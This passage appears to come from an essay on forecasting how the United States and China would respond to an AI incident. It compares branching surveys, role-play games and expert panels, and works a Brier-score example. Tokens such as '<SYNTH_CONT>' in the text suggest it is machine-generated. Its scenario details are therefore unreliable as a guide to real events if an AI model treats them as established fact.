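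China's response would in turn depend on whether Washington shared its evidence or went straight to accusations, and Washington's choice might depend on what Beijing had said that morning. Three options at each of four moves produce 81 paths, far too many for a 44-minute survey. A role-play follows only one path at a time, but its players may do something that nobody thought to list.

An organiser could therefore start ten games from the same incident, use the share of Chinese teams that offer inspections as a first estimate for the middle column, and ask a panel to estimate the last column. If no serious incident happens by 2029, nobody will be able to score these estimates, but smaller incidents happen often enough for a panel to practise on. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a panel could have estimated the chance that the United States would announce a channel with China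 for AI incidents within three months of such an attack. The United States announced one in September, so a panelist who had said 10 per cent would have a Brier score of 0.81.
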